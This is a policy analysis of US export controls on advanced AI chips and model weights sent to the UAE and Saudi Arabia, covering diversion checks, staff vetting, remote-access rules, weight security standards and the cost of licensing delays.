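Chips are easier to divert before they are installed and after an operator has retired them. US authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China, according to a Reuters report cited by Hussain (2026) in *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*. Hussain suggested making chip trackers a formal part of the agreement with the UAE and tying future shipments to the country's compliance record. The UAE would then have known about the tracking and had a reason to cooperate. The July 2026 rule does not tie future shipments to that record.

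### Audits and inspections

The 2025 VEU guidelines relied partly on outside assessors for the annual certificate of compliance. An assessor had to be accredited by FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, and have experience certifying a provider at FedRAMP's highest security level. Using outside assessors would have spared BIS much of the technical work, but the operator would normally have hired and paid the assessor, giving the assessor some reason to be lenient.

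Government inspections avoid that problem but require the host government's consent. When BIS opened the Data Center VEU program, it said in *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) that operators might have to agree to on-site compliance reviews.

BIS has limited staff for this work. Its export control officer in the UAE also has to watch for illicit trade in many other goods that pass through the country's ports and airports. Nvidia visits customers after delivery to check that chips are where they should be, but it has a commercial interest in keeping those customers.

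A small team could do a useful inspection without examining every chip. If 1,000 chips were missing from a site with 100,000, a random check of 300 serial numbers would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing chip. If only 100 were missing, the chance would fall to about 26%.

These odds assume that the inspectors choose the chips and give little warning. Patel and colleagues recommended unannounced inspections for this reason. An operator that knew which racks the inspectors would open could make sure those were full.

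### Penalties and secrecy

Under the Export Control Reform Act, courts can fine willful violators up to $1 million per violation and imprison individuals for up to 20 years. BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, so a $1 billion diversion could lead to a $2 billion fine. Microsoft has U.S. assets that the government could seize to collect it. Collecting from an Emirati company like G42 would be harder, and the stronger threat against G42 is the loss of future chips.

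The guidelines would have let BIS revoke an operator's authorization in one country or worldwide, and deny it further chips or licenses. Penalties this severe suit a major diversion but are hard to use for a late report or a faulty camera, particularly when Washington also wants the host government's investment and military cooperation. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) instead proposed automatic "snapbacks", which no known Gulf agreement contains. Contracts would reduce a partner's computing quota after a violation and restore it once someone had verified that the problem was fixed. A smaller, automatic penalty would be more credible because officials would not have to start a diplomatic dispute each time they imposed it.

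Secrecy makes all these checks harder to judge. The Export Control Reform Act generally lets the government withhold license information unless the commerce secretary decides releasing it is in the national interest. Withholding it protects companies' trade secrets and keeps some details from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from learning whether BIS has inspected a site, what it found, or whether it excused a violation. BIS does name approved operators and their sites in the regulations under the Data Center VEU program.

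Even members of Congress have had trouble finding out what the government told Nvidia. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator was demanding letters from the Commerce Department that would show whether the department had warned Nvidia about Megaspeed.

### Which checks survive without a license?

Diversion is still illegal for approved buyers in the UAE. Exporters must also keep shipment records for five years, with or without a license, so investigators could reconstruct what Nvidia sold and to whom.

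Approved buyers no longer have most of the routine duties that would help BIS notice a diversion. BIS can still ask to visit a site, and a buyer that refused would risk its place on the approved-entity list. G42 has particular reason to agree because its approval expires in April 2027. The American companies' approvals have no expiry date, so BIS has less leverage over them, although it can investigate them in the United States.

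| Check | Humain, under license | Approved buyers in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unauthorized transfers | In force | In force |
| Regular reports to BIS | In force; contents and schedule unpublished | Not required |
| Annual outside audit | Not known | Not required by export rules |
| On-site inspection | Commerce promised continuous monitoring; inspection terms unpublished | No duty to admit inspectors under the UAE rule |
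| Nvidia's location software | Company policy; probably applies to Humain's Nvidia chips | Company policy; probably applies to Core42 but not to US companies |
| Loss of future chips | BIS can revoke or deny licenses | BIS can remove a buyer from the approved-entity list |

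## Who may enter the site, and who may use its computers?

No export rule now requires approved buyers in the UAE to vet the people who work on their machines. G42 still vets its staff, but mainly because it has promised to. Export law is stricter about customers. Since November 19, 2026, operators outside the United States have needed a license to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Smaller rentals need no license, and a careless operator may not discover who its customer really is.

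### Vetting the staff

Paragraph 18 of the 2025 VEU guidelines, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, has the most detailed public rules on staff, but BIS never enforced them.

An operator would have needed a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center "or corresponding systems." The quoted phrase covers administrators who never enter the building. An engineer in another country who can replace a server's software over the network may be more dangerous than an on-site guard.

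The paragraph was more specific about people who could enter without an escort:

- The operator had to check their names against US Treasury sanctions lists.
- It was supposed to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country or Macau, or for an organization on the Entity List or a sanctions list.
- People who had worked for other companies headquartered in those places needed extra vetting. The operator had to look for continuing ties or obligations that might lead them to act for such a company.

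Background checks cover only a person's past, so the operator also had to run an insider-threat program based on US government guidance. Such programs are meant to detect changes after hiring, for example when a technician starts asking for access the job does not require.

Paragraph 18 had no nationality test, but Semafor reported that G42 does not let Chinese nationals work at its data centers. G42 would therefore turn away a Chinese citizen who had worked only for American companies, even though that person could pass paragraph 18. An Emirati engineer who once worked at Huawei would pass a nationality test but fail paragraph 18, because Huawei is on the Entity List.

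| Test | How easy it is to apply | Whom it misses | Whom it may exclude needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | A passport usually settles it | Agents with other passports; people who have changed citizenship | Chinese citizens with no ties to the state |
| Past employer | Depends on honest résumés and employers who reply | People who hide a job; people whom a foreign service recruits later | A former clerk in a Lebanese ministry, because Lebanon is in D:5 |
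| Sanctions and export blacklists | A quick name search | Anyone Washington has not identified | People who share a listed name, until the operator clears them |

Blacklists can also miss a listed company's subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended this "50 Percent Rule" weeks later as part of a trade deal with China, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). Unless BIS has extended the suspension, operators now need to know who owns a company as well as whether it is listed.

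### How this compares with a security clearance

A US security clearance involves a much more thorough check. Applicants, who normally must be US citizens, disclose their foreign contacts, travel, debts and criminal records. Government investigators check the answers and may interview former colleagues and neighbors. A government agency then decides whether to grant the clearance, and keeps monitoring the person afterward. Under paragraph 18, the operator would have done the vetting itself, without access to intelligence files, and the paragraph did not mention debts or foreign relatives.

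But clearances are not the normal standard for commercial data centers in the United States either, and even the rules for sensitive government work have failed there. For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*). People handling sensitive data were supposed to be US citizens or permanent residents, but Microsoft worked around this by having "digital escorts" supervise the foreign engineers. Top Pentagon officials said they had not known about the program, which Congress has since banned.

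Paragraph 18 had a similar weakness because its specific tests applied only to people without an escort. An escort can stop a visiting technician from opening the wrong cabinet, but can't notice that a command creates a hidden account without understanding the command.

### Why vetting is harder with a migrant workforce

Most workers in the UAE are foreigners. Just Security cites an estimate that about 15% of the country's AI specialists were educated there, compared with nearly 70% in the United States and over half in Saudi Arabia. The estimate does not count migrants directly, since Emiratis also study abroad, but it indicates that most of the education records needed to vet these specialists are in other countries.

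Suppose Khazna wants to hire an engineer who grew up in India, studied in Malaysia and worked in Qatar. The company would need records from all three countries but could not compel anyone there to provide them. It would also struggle to find out whether a foreign government was putting pressure on the engineer's family. A clean background check is therefore weaker evidence for a migrant than for a citizen, though these difficulties don't make migrants less trustworthy.

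Strict rules also reduce the number of eligible recruits. D:5 includes Lebanon and Sudan as well as China, and a ban on anyone who has worked for those governments could exclude former employees of their public hospitals and universities. Just Security expects the war with Iran to make skilled workers harder to attract and keep, which may tempt operators to relax voluntary rules. In Saudi Arabia, Humain's license may require staff vetting, but BIS has not published the terms.

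### Why renting a chip is not exporting it

A remote customer sends a program and data to the chips over a network and receives the results. Export law covers movements of "items," meaning goods, software and technology, but the operator keeps the chips and sells a service. BIS therefore did not treat cloud computing services as exports, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains.

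The older controls on Chinese-headquartered companies left the same gap because they cover only chips "destined for" those companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

BIS could close the gap one license at a time, by refusing to approve chip shipments unless the operator agreed to limit who used the chips. Microsoft's 2024 license banned training for people from D:5 countries, according to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*.

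BIS later wrote a similar condition into its published policy on certain chips for China. Since January 2026, buyers there have had to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorized remote access, according to the Federal Register (2026). Six months later, BIS exempted the approved UAE buyers from licensing without requiring them to check their customers. Its November rule partly corrected this by requiring data centers to investigate their customers' ownership.

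### What a customer check has to find out

Customer checks come from banking, where they help expose money laundering. A data center operator needs to know where a customer is registered, who ultimately owns it, who pays its bills and why it wants the chips. The operator then has to compare the answers with what the customer does. If a new Singapore company with four employees rents 2,000 chips and a firm in Hong Kong pays the bill, the operator has good reason to ask more questions, though a legitimate startup could fit the same description.

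In a May 2025 interview with The Cipher Brief, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said cloud access was a greater concern than smuggling, which she thought inspections and location tracking could manage fairly well. She warned about shell companies, citing the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which had unknowingly made chips for Huawei because it did not look closely enough at an intermediary. She said even US operators had no duty to know in depth who was using their computing power, and she thought the United States would find it harder still to ensure that operators in another country checked their users properly.

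A data center operator that rents thousands of chips to an approved reseller will not know who is using them unless the reseller has to disclose its customers. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the center of the Nvidia hearings, of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The November rule covers indirect access, so an operator cannot avoid it by renting through an intermediary.

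The 2025 VEU guidelines would have required operators to consider what customers did as well as where they came from. Paragraph 9 made them responsible for preventing uses that enabled censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses, whatever the customer's country. This could have brought operators into conflict with Emirati security agencies. BIS never enforced the paragraph, and UAE government agencies are now approved to receive chips themselves.

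### Limits on training the largest models

Paragraph 7 of the guidelines would have kept the largest training runs in the United States and a short list of close allies, which did not include the UAE or Saudi Arabia. It covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold given in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's account of the AI Diffusion Rule. Approved operators would have needed BIS's permission to train any part of such a model elsewhere. They also could not have rented machines in an allied country, such as Norway, to a company like G42 to train one.

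A site's output can be estimated with a simple formula:

**training operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds**

G42's November 2025 license alone covered enough chips to cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. This estimate assumes that 35,000 GB300s each sustain about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or roughly 40% of their peak speed at 16-bit precision.

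The paragraph allowed inference and some fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Fine-tuning could use up to 25% of the operations in the original training. For a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit was 5 × 10²⁵, which would take the same 35,000 chips more than two weeks. An American company could therefore have done substantial development in Abu Dhabi while keeping the initial training in the United States.

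BIS never enforced this limit, and no known export rule now stops OpenAI from training its largest model at Stargate UAE, or G42 from training its own.

G42 says it watches for unusually large training runs, a measure that is now voluntary. Training tends to keep thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks while they exchange large amounts of data, whereas the load from inference usually rises and falls with demand. An operator can therefore spot a likely training run and estimate its size from the number of chips and their running time, without reading the customer's data.

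A customer who wants to hide a training run could divide it among several accounts or pause it from time to time. Scientific simulations can also look like training. Monitoring mainly helps the operator decide which customers to question, and it works best when the operator already knows which accounts belong to the same customer.

### Did the July 2026 rule open the UAE's computers to China?

Just Security argued in July that the new UAE rule had removed limits on China's remote access to data centers there, because those limits were in export licenses that no longer applied. This was largely right at the time, because the remaining controls were much narrower.

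The most relevant rule was the one BIS had described in its May 13, 2025, guidance, on training models for Chinese companies when the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance also covered operators that already had the chips. But it did not ban ordinary commercial training, and an operator would rarely know that a Chinese customer's general-purpose model had a military use.

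From July 10 to November 18, an approved operator in the UAE could probably rent thousands of chips to a Chinese company for commercial work without a license. Microsoft's contract with G42 still barred Chinese firms from training models with Microsoft's technology, and G42 still did its own screening. No public evidence shows that any approved operator made such a deal.

The claim is now mostly out of date, because the November rule applies to data centers "wherever located," as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put it, including those of approved UAE buyers. Unlike the reported terms of Microsoft's license, the rule covers inference as well as training. But it applies only above a threshold equal to about 760 H100s, or roughly three racks of GB300s, and BIS will consider applications case by case rather than ban the rentals.

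That threshold is low enough to prevent the largest training runs. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, though they could perform 10²⁴ in about 38 days. A Chinese company might also rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. It would struggle to combine those chips for one large training run, but it could use them for separate experiments or to serve a finished model.

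The rule classifies a company by where it is headquartered, so a startup that Chinese engineers founded in Singapore would not normally count as Chinese. However, Microsoft's old license might have barred those engineers from training models at its UAE site.

BIS has an unusual way to press host governments to help. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under its export rules. The UAE has had more to lose from a downgrade since it joined Country Group A:5 in July.

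### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

BIS wrote the November rule as a control on how chips are used, so it did not have to classify cloud computing as an export. The rule can apply to chips already abroad because the EAR treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, points out that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access. Operators might therefore challenge BIS's reasoning in court.

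The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority to license remote access and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. Its version would let the government control remote access where use of an item could pose a "serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

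The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). It was still moving through Congress on July 30, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the separate Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly, and it wants Congress to broaden the definition.

The act could make its biggest difference inside the United States. The November rule covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. For now, an operator may need a license to provide computing power to that company from a data center in Abu Dhabi but not from one in the United States.

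## What protects model weights held abroad?

No published US rule now specifies how companies should guard model weights at a site in the Gulf. BIS wrote detailed requirements in January 2025 but never enforced them, and in November 2026 it removed the export control behind them. Security now depends mainly on the companies that own the models and run the machines. Their measures can probably stop ordinary criminals and many dishonest technicians. A foreign intelligence service is much harder to stop, especially if the host government helps it.

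### Why the weights have to go abroad

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chips need the weights to calculate each token. A data center in Abu Dhabi that answers queries by itself therefore needs a complete copy of the weights.

A company could keep part of a model's weights in Virginia and the rest in the Gulf, but the model would then be too slow for most commercial services. Each token would require a round trip between the two sites, which are about 11,000 km apart. That takes at least 110 milliseconds, so each user would get roughly nine tokens a second at most.

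If the whole model stays in Virginia, no copy of the weights leaves the United States. The prompt and the answer each cross the ocean only once, so the delay is barely noticeable in a chat. But the company then cannot use the Gulf's electricity to run the model, which was a main reason to build there.

Export law has also treated the two arrangements differently. BIS has long held that sending software abroad is an export, but that letting foreigners use it on a US server is not, as long as they receive no code (law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). By that reasoning, copying weights to Abu Dhabi is an export, while answering an Emirati customer's prompt from Virginia is not.

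### Does any US rule control their export?

For a few months in early 2025, BIS planned to require licenses for exporting model weights worldwide. Entry 4E091 of the AI Diffusion Rule covered closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies from the United States and close allies could have sent weights to most countries without a license if the receiving facility met the requirements in three paragraphs of the 2025 VEU guidelines, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains.

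BIS never enforced the entry, and Morrison Foerster confirms that the November 2026 rule removed it. In the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) lists further deletions, including the provision that extended the control to certain weights produced abroad with American technology. Without that provision, US export controls may not cover a model that G42 trains from scratch in Abu Dhabi, even on American chips.

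Gayed also lists the Data Center VEU framework in section 748.15 among the deletions. That makes it more likely that the guidelines are gone, but it also casts some doubt on whether the older VEU program survives. Whether the guidelines survive matters little for weights, because their storage rules applied only to models under entry 4E091.

The government can still act against a particular company. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export its Mythos and Fable models or release them to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In response, Anthropic withdrew the models from all users. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog pointed out that the order raised the unsettled question of whether a company exports anything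 when it answers a prompt from abroad.

Commerce later withdrew the requirement after a security review with Anthropic, Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The department had acted under a Part 744 power that lets BIS require a license by letter to a company, without first publishing a rule. An American company can therefore generally send weights to its own site in Abu Dhabi today, but a similar letter could stop the next transfer.

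Part 744's restrictions on weapons uses and blacklisted organizations also remain in force. BIS can attach conditions on weights to chip licenses. Its January 2026 policy on certain chips for China restricts transfers of model weights trained on them, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Humain's unpublished license terms may include a similar restriction.

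### Where BIS would have allowed weights

Paragraph 8 of the 2025 VEU guidelines, which CustomsMobile reproduces, would have let approved operators store the most advanced closed weights in any country on a short list of close allies. Elsewhere, a facility would have qualified only if a company headquartered in the United States or a listed ally owned or operated it, and if it met the guidelines' physical security, cybersecurity and staff requirements by January 15, 2026. Operators could not have stored these weights in Macau or in group D:5 countries.

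Stargate UAE could have qualified because OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it. A data center that Core42 or Humain owned and ran would not have qualified, however well the company guarded it.

The words "owned or operated" left a gap. An American company could have owned a building in Riyadh and hired a Saudi firm to run the machines, and the site would still have passed this part of the test. The operator matters more than the owner for protecting weights because the operator's staff can log in to the machines.

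### The building and the yearly audit

Paragraph 14 set the general security standard by requiring operators to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's baseline for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. BIS added nine controls from the same NIST catalog that G42 says it follows in principle. These include round-the-clock guards at the entrances and tests in which hired specialists try to break into the building.

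BIS wanted operators to rate weights "high" for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The integrity and availability ratings matter because an attacker might tamper with a model or destroy it instead of stealing it. The yearly outside audit would have covered these requirements.

The building itself had to meet several specific requirements:

- Server areas could have no windows.
- Guards had to patrol at all hours, or the operator had to install a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time.
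- The site had to follow three sections of a Defense Department construction standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence.

The site did not have to meet the whole military standard, and 15 minutes is long enough for an intruder to remove a drive. The alarm would make such a theft hard to hide but would not stop the intruder from taking the weights.

An operator would have to update paragraph 14 before adopting it today, because FedRAMP's 2026 rules replace the Moderate and High baselines with certification classes A to D, according to the security company InfusionPoints (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted security recommendations for AI data centers that could eventually give operators a newer public standard. The recommendations are voluntary for private companies, according to Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

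### The six-month test

Paragraph 15 dealt with theft over a network. Its first requirement was that operators store weights on devices that no other organization used. Cloud companies often put several customers' data on the same equipment, and a flaw in the software that keeps the customers separate could expose the weights. Taken literally, the paragraph would have required Microsoft to keep OpenAI's weights and Anthropic's on separate devices.

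The operator then had to examine every interface through which someone could reach the weights, even indirectly. It had to work out the rate at which each one legitimately needed to send data, cap the output at that rate and monitor it. Without a cap, a thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy 2 terabytes of weights in less than half an hour.

A stricter rule applied if the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights in six months or less. The threshold is easy to calculate:

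**threshold rate = size of the weights ÷ six months**

For 2 terabytes, that is roughly 127 kilobytes a second (2 × 10¹² bytes divided by about 15.8 million seconds). An interface that could send data at that rate or faster had to be narrow and well defined, accepting only certain requests, such as "answer this prompt." The operator also had to review it thoroughly and secure it against attempts to extract the model.

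Most commercial services would have exceeded the threshold. If 1,000 users each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the service sends out about 200 kilobytes a second. The test would still have allowed that service, but it would have kept customers from running their own commands on the machines that held the weights.

The test is less strict than it looks because a thief may not need the whole file at its original size. Engineers can often store weights using 4 bits per number instead of 16, with some loss of quality. That would shrink 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes, which a thief could send out in about 46 days at 127 kilobytes a second. To keep the transfer time at six months, BIS would have had to lower the threshold to about 32 kilobytes a second.

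The test also applied to each interface separately. Ten interfaces each sending 100 kilobytes a second would all have fallen below the threshold, but together they could have released the weights in 23 days, or in less than six days if the weights were compressed. A limit on the site's total output would have closed this gap.

The threshold also rises with the size of the model, so a 4-terabyte model could have had interfaces twice as fast. BIS did not explain why it chose six months. A company may have released a better model by then, but the stolen one would still work.

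These limits suit inference better than training. A site that only answers queries must receive weights but rarely has to send them out, so its operator can block large outgoing transfers. A company that fine-tunes a model in Abu Dhabi and wants the result in Virginia within a day must send about 23 megabytes a second, roughly 180 times the threshold.

Output limits don't stop a technician from carrying a drive out of the data center. They also do little to stop a customer from training an imitation on the model's answers, because that takes far less data than the weights contain.

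### Which attackers could these measures stop?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the US research organization RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system should be able to withstand. BIS did not tie its guidelines to these levels, so the last column below is an estimate.

| Level | Attackers | How well the 2025 VEU guidelines would have worked |
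|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Very well |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Well |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Fairly well, if the operator applied them carefully |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | Partly; output limits and narrow interfaces would slow an attack |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Poorly |

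China's intelligence services probably belong in one of the last two rows, depending on how much they want a particular model. So even full compliance would have left a serious risk from China, the country that worries Washington most. Konstantin Pilz, then a researcher at the Special Competitive Studies Project, told the news site Transformer in 2024 that the United States would also have less intelligence capability to investigate a theft abroad.

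SL5 is still a goal. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach it. The first version of the detailed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the aim as security that could "plausibly thwart" the most capable states, which falls short of a guarantee.

The levels also fit poorly for a host government such as the UAE, which may have fewer skilled hackers than China but has legal power over the site and its staff.

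Training a model abroad exposes research methods as well as weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these methods are spread across code, documents and people's knowledge, and that someone can pass on some insights in a brief conversation. An output limit would not catch that kind of leak. A company that uses its Gulf site only for inference has fewer of these secrets there.

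### Encryption while the model is running

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a drive or in transit. But the chips normally have to decrypt the weights to use them, and anyone who can read the machine's memory at that point can copy them.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The details vary, but a company could use it in Abu Dhabi roughly as follows:

1. The company sends the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key in the United States.
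2. When a server starts, its processors measure the software they are running and sign the result with a secret built into the hardware.
3. The company's own system checks the signature and releases the key only to a genuine machine with approved software.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the server's administrators cannot read.

If the company encrypts the weights and keeps the key elsewhere, a G42 technician who removed a drive could not read the weights on it. Encryption also helps if the host government seizes the site. Once the servers lose power, they need the key again to run the model, and the company can refuse to send it.

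Physical access is the main weakness. Engineers designed these systems largely to protect customers from malicious software and cloud administrators. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected processors by attaching equipment to the hardware. A remote hacker cannot do this, but a government that controls the building could give its specialists months to try.

Confidential computing also depends on the approved software, because an attacker may be able to use a flaw in it to send out the weights. Employees who can approve new software or release keys could also be bribed or threatened, so the company should not give those powers to staff in the host country.

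Nvidia introduced confidential computing in its GPUs with the H100, so the newer chips in the Gulf support it, while Microsoft's older A100s in the UAE do not. The text of the guidelines did not mention encryption during use, and it is unclear whether any company relies on such encryption at a Gulf site.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI has said the most about its plans. Its *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls the Abu Dhabi site the first partnership in OpenAI for Countries, its program for building AI infrastructure with foreign governments. In its security statement for that program, OpenAI promises "hardware-backed security" and strong cryptography, which could include confidential computing. It also says nobody will access its models or information systems without its direct approval.

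OpenAI also promises a risk evaluation before each deployment of a new model, because some advanced models may be too risky for certain locations. It could keep its most capable model out of Abu Dhabi while serving an older one there. But the statement does not name any models or sites, set a target RAND level, or promise an outside audit. OpenAI would judge its own security while under commercial pressure to use an expensive site.

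Microsoft most likely already holds copies of OpenAI's and Anthropic's weights in the UAE. It has not published how it protects those copies, or whether it built the "vault within a vault" that its president, Brad Smith, described in 2024.

Anthropic has no known public policy on keeping its weights in the Gulf. If Microsoft serves Anthropic's models from its own machines in the UAE, Anthropic has to rely on Microsoft to guard the building and vet the people who work there.

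## What do the conditions cost in money and time?

Waiting for export licenses has probably cost some buyers more than guards or audits would, but security was only one reason for the wait. Approved buyers in the UAE stopped needing licenses in July 2026, while Humain in Saudi Arabia still needs them. Operators also pay to run the security controls, and they lose revenue if they must turn away customers or some kinds of work. The UAE has promised to invest in the United States in return for chips, but that investment doesn't make any site more secure.

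### From the framework to the first chips

G42 waited about a year between the announcement of the US-UAE framework and its first reported delivery:

- **May 2025.** The two governments announced the framework.
- **July 2025.** Some US officials were delaying the deal because they feared the chips could end up in Chinese hands, according to investingLive's *Trump officials holding up efforts to finalize agreement* (2025), which summarized a *Wall Street Journal* report.
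- **September and October 2025.** BIS licensed chips for Microsoft, Oracle and other American companies, but not for G42.
- **November 19, 2025.** The Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain.
- **March 2026.** The two governments' working group on the partnership met for the first time.
- **May 8, 2026.** The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first batch had arrived, as reported in The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026).

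G42 waited about six months for a license and almost six more for the announced delivery. Humain won approval on the same day as G42, subject to the same announced requirements, but had its first chips before the new year, according to Arabian Business' *HUMAIN Receives First NVIDIA AI GPUs*. The requirements therefore do not necessarily delay a first delivery for long. G42 may have waited longer because BIS was still settling terms with the company, because buildings were unfinished, or because of the war that reached the Gulf in early 2026.

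### What a year's delay is worth

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, to estimate the cost of delay. The model values a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center in each of ten countries by adding up twelve years of revenue, subtracting construction, equipment, running costs and taxes, and adding an estimate of what the business would be worth afterward. The total for a site in the United States was roughly $10 billion.

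Delay lowers that value mainly because revenue arrives later. At full capacity, the site would at first take in nearly $200 million a month, so a year's delay would postpone more than $2 billion in sales. The loss is much smaller than that because the model assumes the site still runs for twelve years, starting later. It discounts future money at about 6% a year after inflation, and a simple formula comes close to its result:

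**loss from a one-year delay = value × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06)**

For a $10 billion site, the formula gives a cost of $566 million, and the full model gives $543 million. By comparison, doubling the price of electricity would cost the same site $441 million.

Losses at a 200-megawatt site, the size of Stargate UAE's first stage, should be about twice as large because most costs scale with computing capacity.

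| Delay | Loss at a 100-megawatt US site | Doubled for 200 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | $356 million |
| 6 months | $353 million | $706 million |
| 1 year | $543 million | $1.09 billion |
| 18 months | $877 million | $1.75 billion |

On these figures, a six-month delay to Stargate's first 200 megawatts would cost about $700 million, and a full year would cost about $1.1 billion. These are rough estimates from a model of a US site. The model assumes that each chip rents for $10 an hour at first and is busy 70% of the time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found similar results for other countries, but they consider their revenue estimates much less certain than their cost estimates.

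A late license costs this much only if the site is otherwise ready, and Stargate UAE was not. In October 2025, before it had its license, G42 said that construction was ahead of schedule and that it had already bought the equipment with the longest delivery times, according to Informa Connect. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an undated satellite analysis, showed two partly built halls and no computers running, and Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction on November 23, 2026. Chips normally go in last, so if G42 had received them in mid-2025, it would have had to store them or send them to another data center.

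The licensing delay therefore probably cost Stargate far less than $1.1 billion. Microsoft had more to lose because it already had working data centers in the UAE and had almost run out of computing capacity there when its licenses came. A company in that position loses sales each month it waits for chips.

### How much of the delay was about security?

Security was one cause of the delay. The July 2025 report said the deal might stay on hold unless the UAE accepted revised terms. NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a syndicated Bloomberg report, said some officials also thought the security conditions in the May agreement weren't detailed enough. Washington had at one point planned to approve about 100,000 chips a year but raised the number to 500,000, and some officials felt it had received too little in return, particularly on China.

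Part of the delay therefore came from announcing the deal before settling its security terms. G42's role in the deal was also unclear. The framework was supposed to send G42 a fifth of the chips, but a few weeks after the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips if an approved American operator ran the data center.

Money was another cause of the delay. By October 2025 Lutnick had tied approval of the exports to Emirati investments that were still pending, according to investingLive's *Nvidia's U.A.E. chip deal stalls* (2025). Accounts conflict over who was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report* mentions both private complaints about Lutnick and the Emiratis' slowness to commit money. Just Security also cites infighting within the administration.

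No public account shows how much of the six months was due to each cause. If security negotiations alone added three months, and the site had been ready for its chips, that delay would have cost a 200-megawatt project about $356 million. If the officials would have waited for the investments anyway, the security talks may have added no delay.

### Is the UAE cheaper to begin with?

An operator can more easily absorb the cost of security if it saves money by building in the UAE rather than the United States, but it may save nothing. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares the cost of building and operating a hypothetical 100-megawatt site in each country and finds similar totals. The United States has cheaper energy, a more hospitable natural environment and an established data center industry. Its main disadvantages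 are higher building costs and permitting delays.

GovAI calls its estimates provisional because public data are sparse and nobody had yet built a data center of that size in the UAE. It also left out differences in how long large sites wait for a grid connection, partly because it lacked data. It suggests that subsidies, business opportunities and a wish to hedge against American delays may explain the companies' interest better than low costs do.

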